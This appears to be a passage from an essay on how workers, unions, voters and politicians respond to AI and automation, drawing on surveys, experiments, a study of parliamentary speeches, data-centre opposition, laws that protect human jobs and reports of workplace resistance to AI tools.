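The length of the new contract may matter more than its wording. It runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual, and the writers have largely given up the chance to strike until then. If AI can write a good television drama by then, they could have much less bargaining power in the next negotiation.

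The union has also turned to the courts and to software. In October 2026 it filed arguments supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. It had earlier backed the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries to train a search tool. Thomson Reuters won on appeal in September, though the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The union's eastern branch also offers members software that scrambles a script so that people can read it but most AI models can't, according to Phillips (2026), in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*. Writers can use it without anyone else's consent, but it doesn't protect scripts that AI companies have already copied.

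### Whether automation turns people against machines

Dockworkers and screenwriters knew what threatened them and had unions that could respond. Most people whose jobs are at risk have neither advantage, and researchers have long doubted that they would blame the machines. When the American National Election Studies asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

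The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether this was because people didn't know about the threat. In three experiments, she told people about the jobs that automation could destroy. They did not become less opposed to globalisation or more supportive of policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) notes that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger risk to jobs.

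Other research suggests that the threat of automation does make people angry, but at immigration and trade rather than at the technology. In the 2016 election survey, Americans in occupations at higher risk of automation were more opposed to immigration and free trade agreements, even after researchers adjusted for factors such as education, party and income. The pattern also held among workers such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little competition from imports. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Nicole Wu (2023) used an experiment to study how people cope with a threat from technology they otherwise like. She argues that they try to protect workers by supporting restrictions on foreigners rather than on the technology.

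Politicians have reasons to encourage this. A candidate can promise to close a border or tax imports, but has no equally simple promise to make about software. Voters also enjoy what machines do for them, and a nationalist may be proud of a robot that lets the country make its own steel.

Some of this anger seems to affect how people vote. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated in 2018 that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the 2016 election, if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. Im and colleagues found in 2019 that people in 11 western European countries whose jobs were at risk of automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. These studies can't show why people voted as they did, and factories in the same towns closed for several reasons. Even if automation helped populists win, they had not promised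 to stop it, so voting for them was not necessarily resistance to automation.

Some evidence conflicts with this. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) describes an experiment in which workers who feared automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. In another American experiment, people who had lost work to robots or foreign competition were more nationalist than others, but only if nobody had told them what caused the job losses. Correcting people's beliefs may have more effect on those who have already lost work than it did on Zhang's participants, many of whom were imagining a loss that might never happen.

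### What has changed since 2025

One of Zhang's later results looks much like her first. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) introduces an experiment in which she and Anil Menon told some of 2,440 American adults that advanced AI might arrive soon. Those who were told this thought automation might come somewhat sooner and worried slightly more about unemployment. But their views on policies such as a basic income hardly changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

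Reading a paragraph in a survey may affect people too little to show how they respond to years of news and experience. Opinion outside these experiments has become more hostile. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people thought new technology at work was good on average, and few wanted to slow it down. Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the recent polls offer little support for "no rage".

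Gallego and colleagues also found that the minority who worried about technology wanted governments to slow it, but showed little extra demand for compensation. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, has a similar result. According to its abstract, a significant part of the public expects AI to harm consumers and replace workers, and this belief predicts support for delaying job losses over helping workers adapt. If the worried minority has grown, as the polls suggest, potential support for laws that slow AI has grown too. Jacobs found that workers who expect AI to damage jobs across their industry are also especially pessimistic about politics.

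Most politicians have not responded to this demand. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 about AI and work, and to classify what each speaker wanted done.

| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Invest in AI and help organisations adopt it | 55.2% |
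| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Legislators hardly discuss the compensation that might persuade people to give up work, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income. AI's effect on work is also still a minor topic, mentioned in only about one speech in 170 even in early 2026.

The radical right sides with business on AI. Its politicians presented AI as an opportunity about as often as conservatives and liberals did, although automation seems to have won radical-right parties votes. Only the radical left mostly wanted to regulate or restrict AI, and its politicians called AI a threat to work in roughly nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view. Greens were evenly split between restricting AI and promoting it, while social democrats leaned towards promoting it. So in many countries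 a worker who wants to vote against automation has few parties to choose from, and the populist party she might pick in anger is likely to speed automation up.

Parties in government were also keener on AI than those in opposition, after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology. The researchers don't claim that taking office makes parties keener. But a government has to worry about growth and rival countries, so a party that wins votes by promising to restrain AI may well do less about it once in power.

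### Data centres, protests and laws

In the United States, people have campaigned against data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks these local campaigns, found that opponents helped block $18 billion worth of projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Chueri and Törnberg write that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in Congress to halt construction of new AI data centres, a few months after Sanders warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs.

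Much of this opposition is about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland rather than irrelevance, and an aluminium smelter would draw the same complaints. A developer who pays for a new power station and a school could win some opponents over. Still, residents who dislike AI for other reasons can join in, and the permit decision gives them a specific occasion to object, which gradual displacement seldom does.

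Street protests against AI have been smaller and often have a different aim. Guido Reichstadter spent weeks on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025 to prevent a catastrophe, not to save jobs. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a 2026 petition called "pacing the frontier". A slower pace would also give other workers more time, so campaigners who fear extinction and those who fear unemployment could want the same law.

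Some laws already reserve work for people. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy on its own, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. New York passed a law in 2024 that stops state agencies from using AI to displace their employees. The main justification for the Illinois law is patient safety, so evidence that AI therapists were safer than human ones would weaken the case for it. The case for New York's law wouldn't depend on how good the AI was, because that law protects workers.

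California's truck drivers came close to winning such a law. In 2023 the legislature voted overwhelmingly to require a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and he vetoed a similar one in 2024. A state that required human drivers would have to accept higher freight prices than its neighbours. Laws that protect human jobs are easiest to keep where customers can't go elsewhere, as with state agencies. The translator's clients, by contrast, could send their manuals to a company abroad.

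### Sabotage at work

Many workers resist AI without a union, a law or a demonstration. In *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 29% of employees, and 44% of those from Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The figures come from the research firm Workplace Intelligence and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. Writer has a clear commercial interest in them, because it can market its product to managers as one that staff will accept.

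It also depends on a very broad definition of sabotage. Some workers had tampered with performance reviews or deliberately done bad work to make AI look useless, which is sabotage in the ordinary sense. But the survey also counted people who put company information into public AI tools or used AI that their employer hadn't approved. An accountant who uses ChatGPT instead of the company's approved chatbot would count as a saboteur, even though she may like AI. Only 30% of the saboteurs, or about 9% of all employees surveyed, said their main reason was fear that AI would take their job.

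Lichtenberg describes another survey, by the company Software Finder, in which half of 1,005 American workers said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Among their reasons was fear of becoming replaceable, cited by 45%. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports on a much larger Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, which suggests a less dramatic explanation for much of this reluctance. Among employees who didn't use the AI tools their employer offered, the most common reason was that they preferred to keep working as they did now (46%). About four in ten had ethical objections, and similar numbers worried about privacy or thought AI wouldn't help. One contract administrator makes her own PowerPoint slides because she spent time learning how.

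These workers may have good reason to be suspicious. Lichtenberg reports that the investment firm Apollo Global Management found that real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI had slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to other occupations since 2023, with no clear loss of jobs. The firm's economists suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI. The dockworkers of 1960 at least got a share of the gains, because employers needed their agreement.

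Quiet refusal is unlikely to win anything similar, because employers who don't know about it have no reason to offer concessions. In the Software Finder survey, 13% of workers admitted to pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. This may protect their skills and pride for a while.
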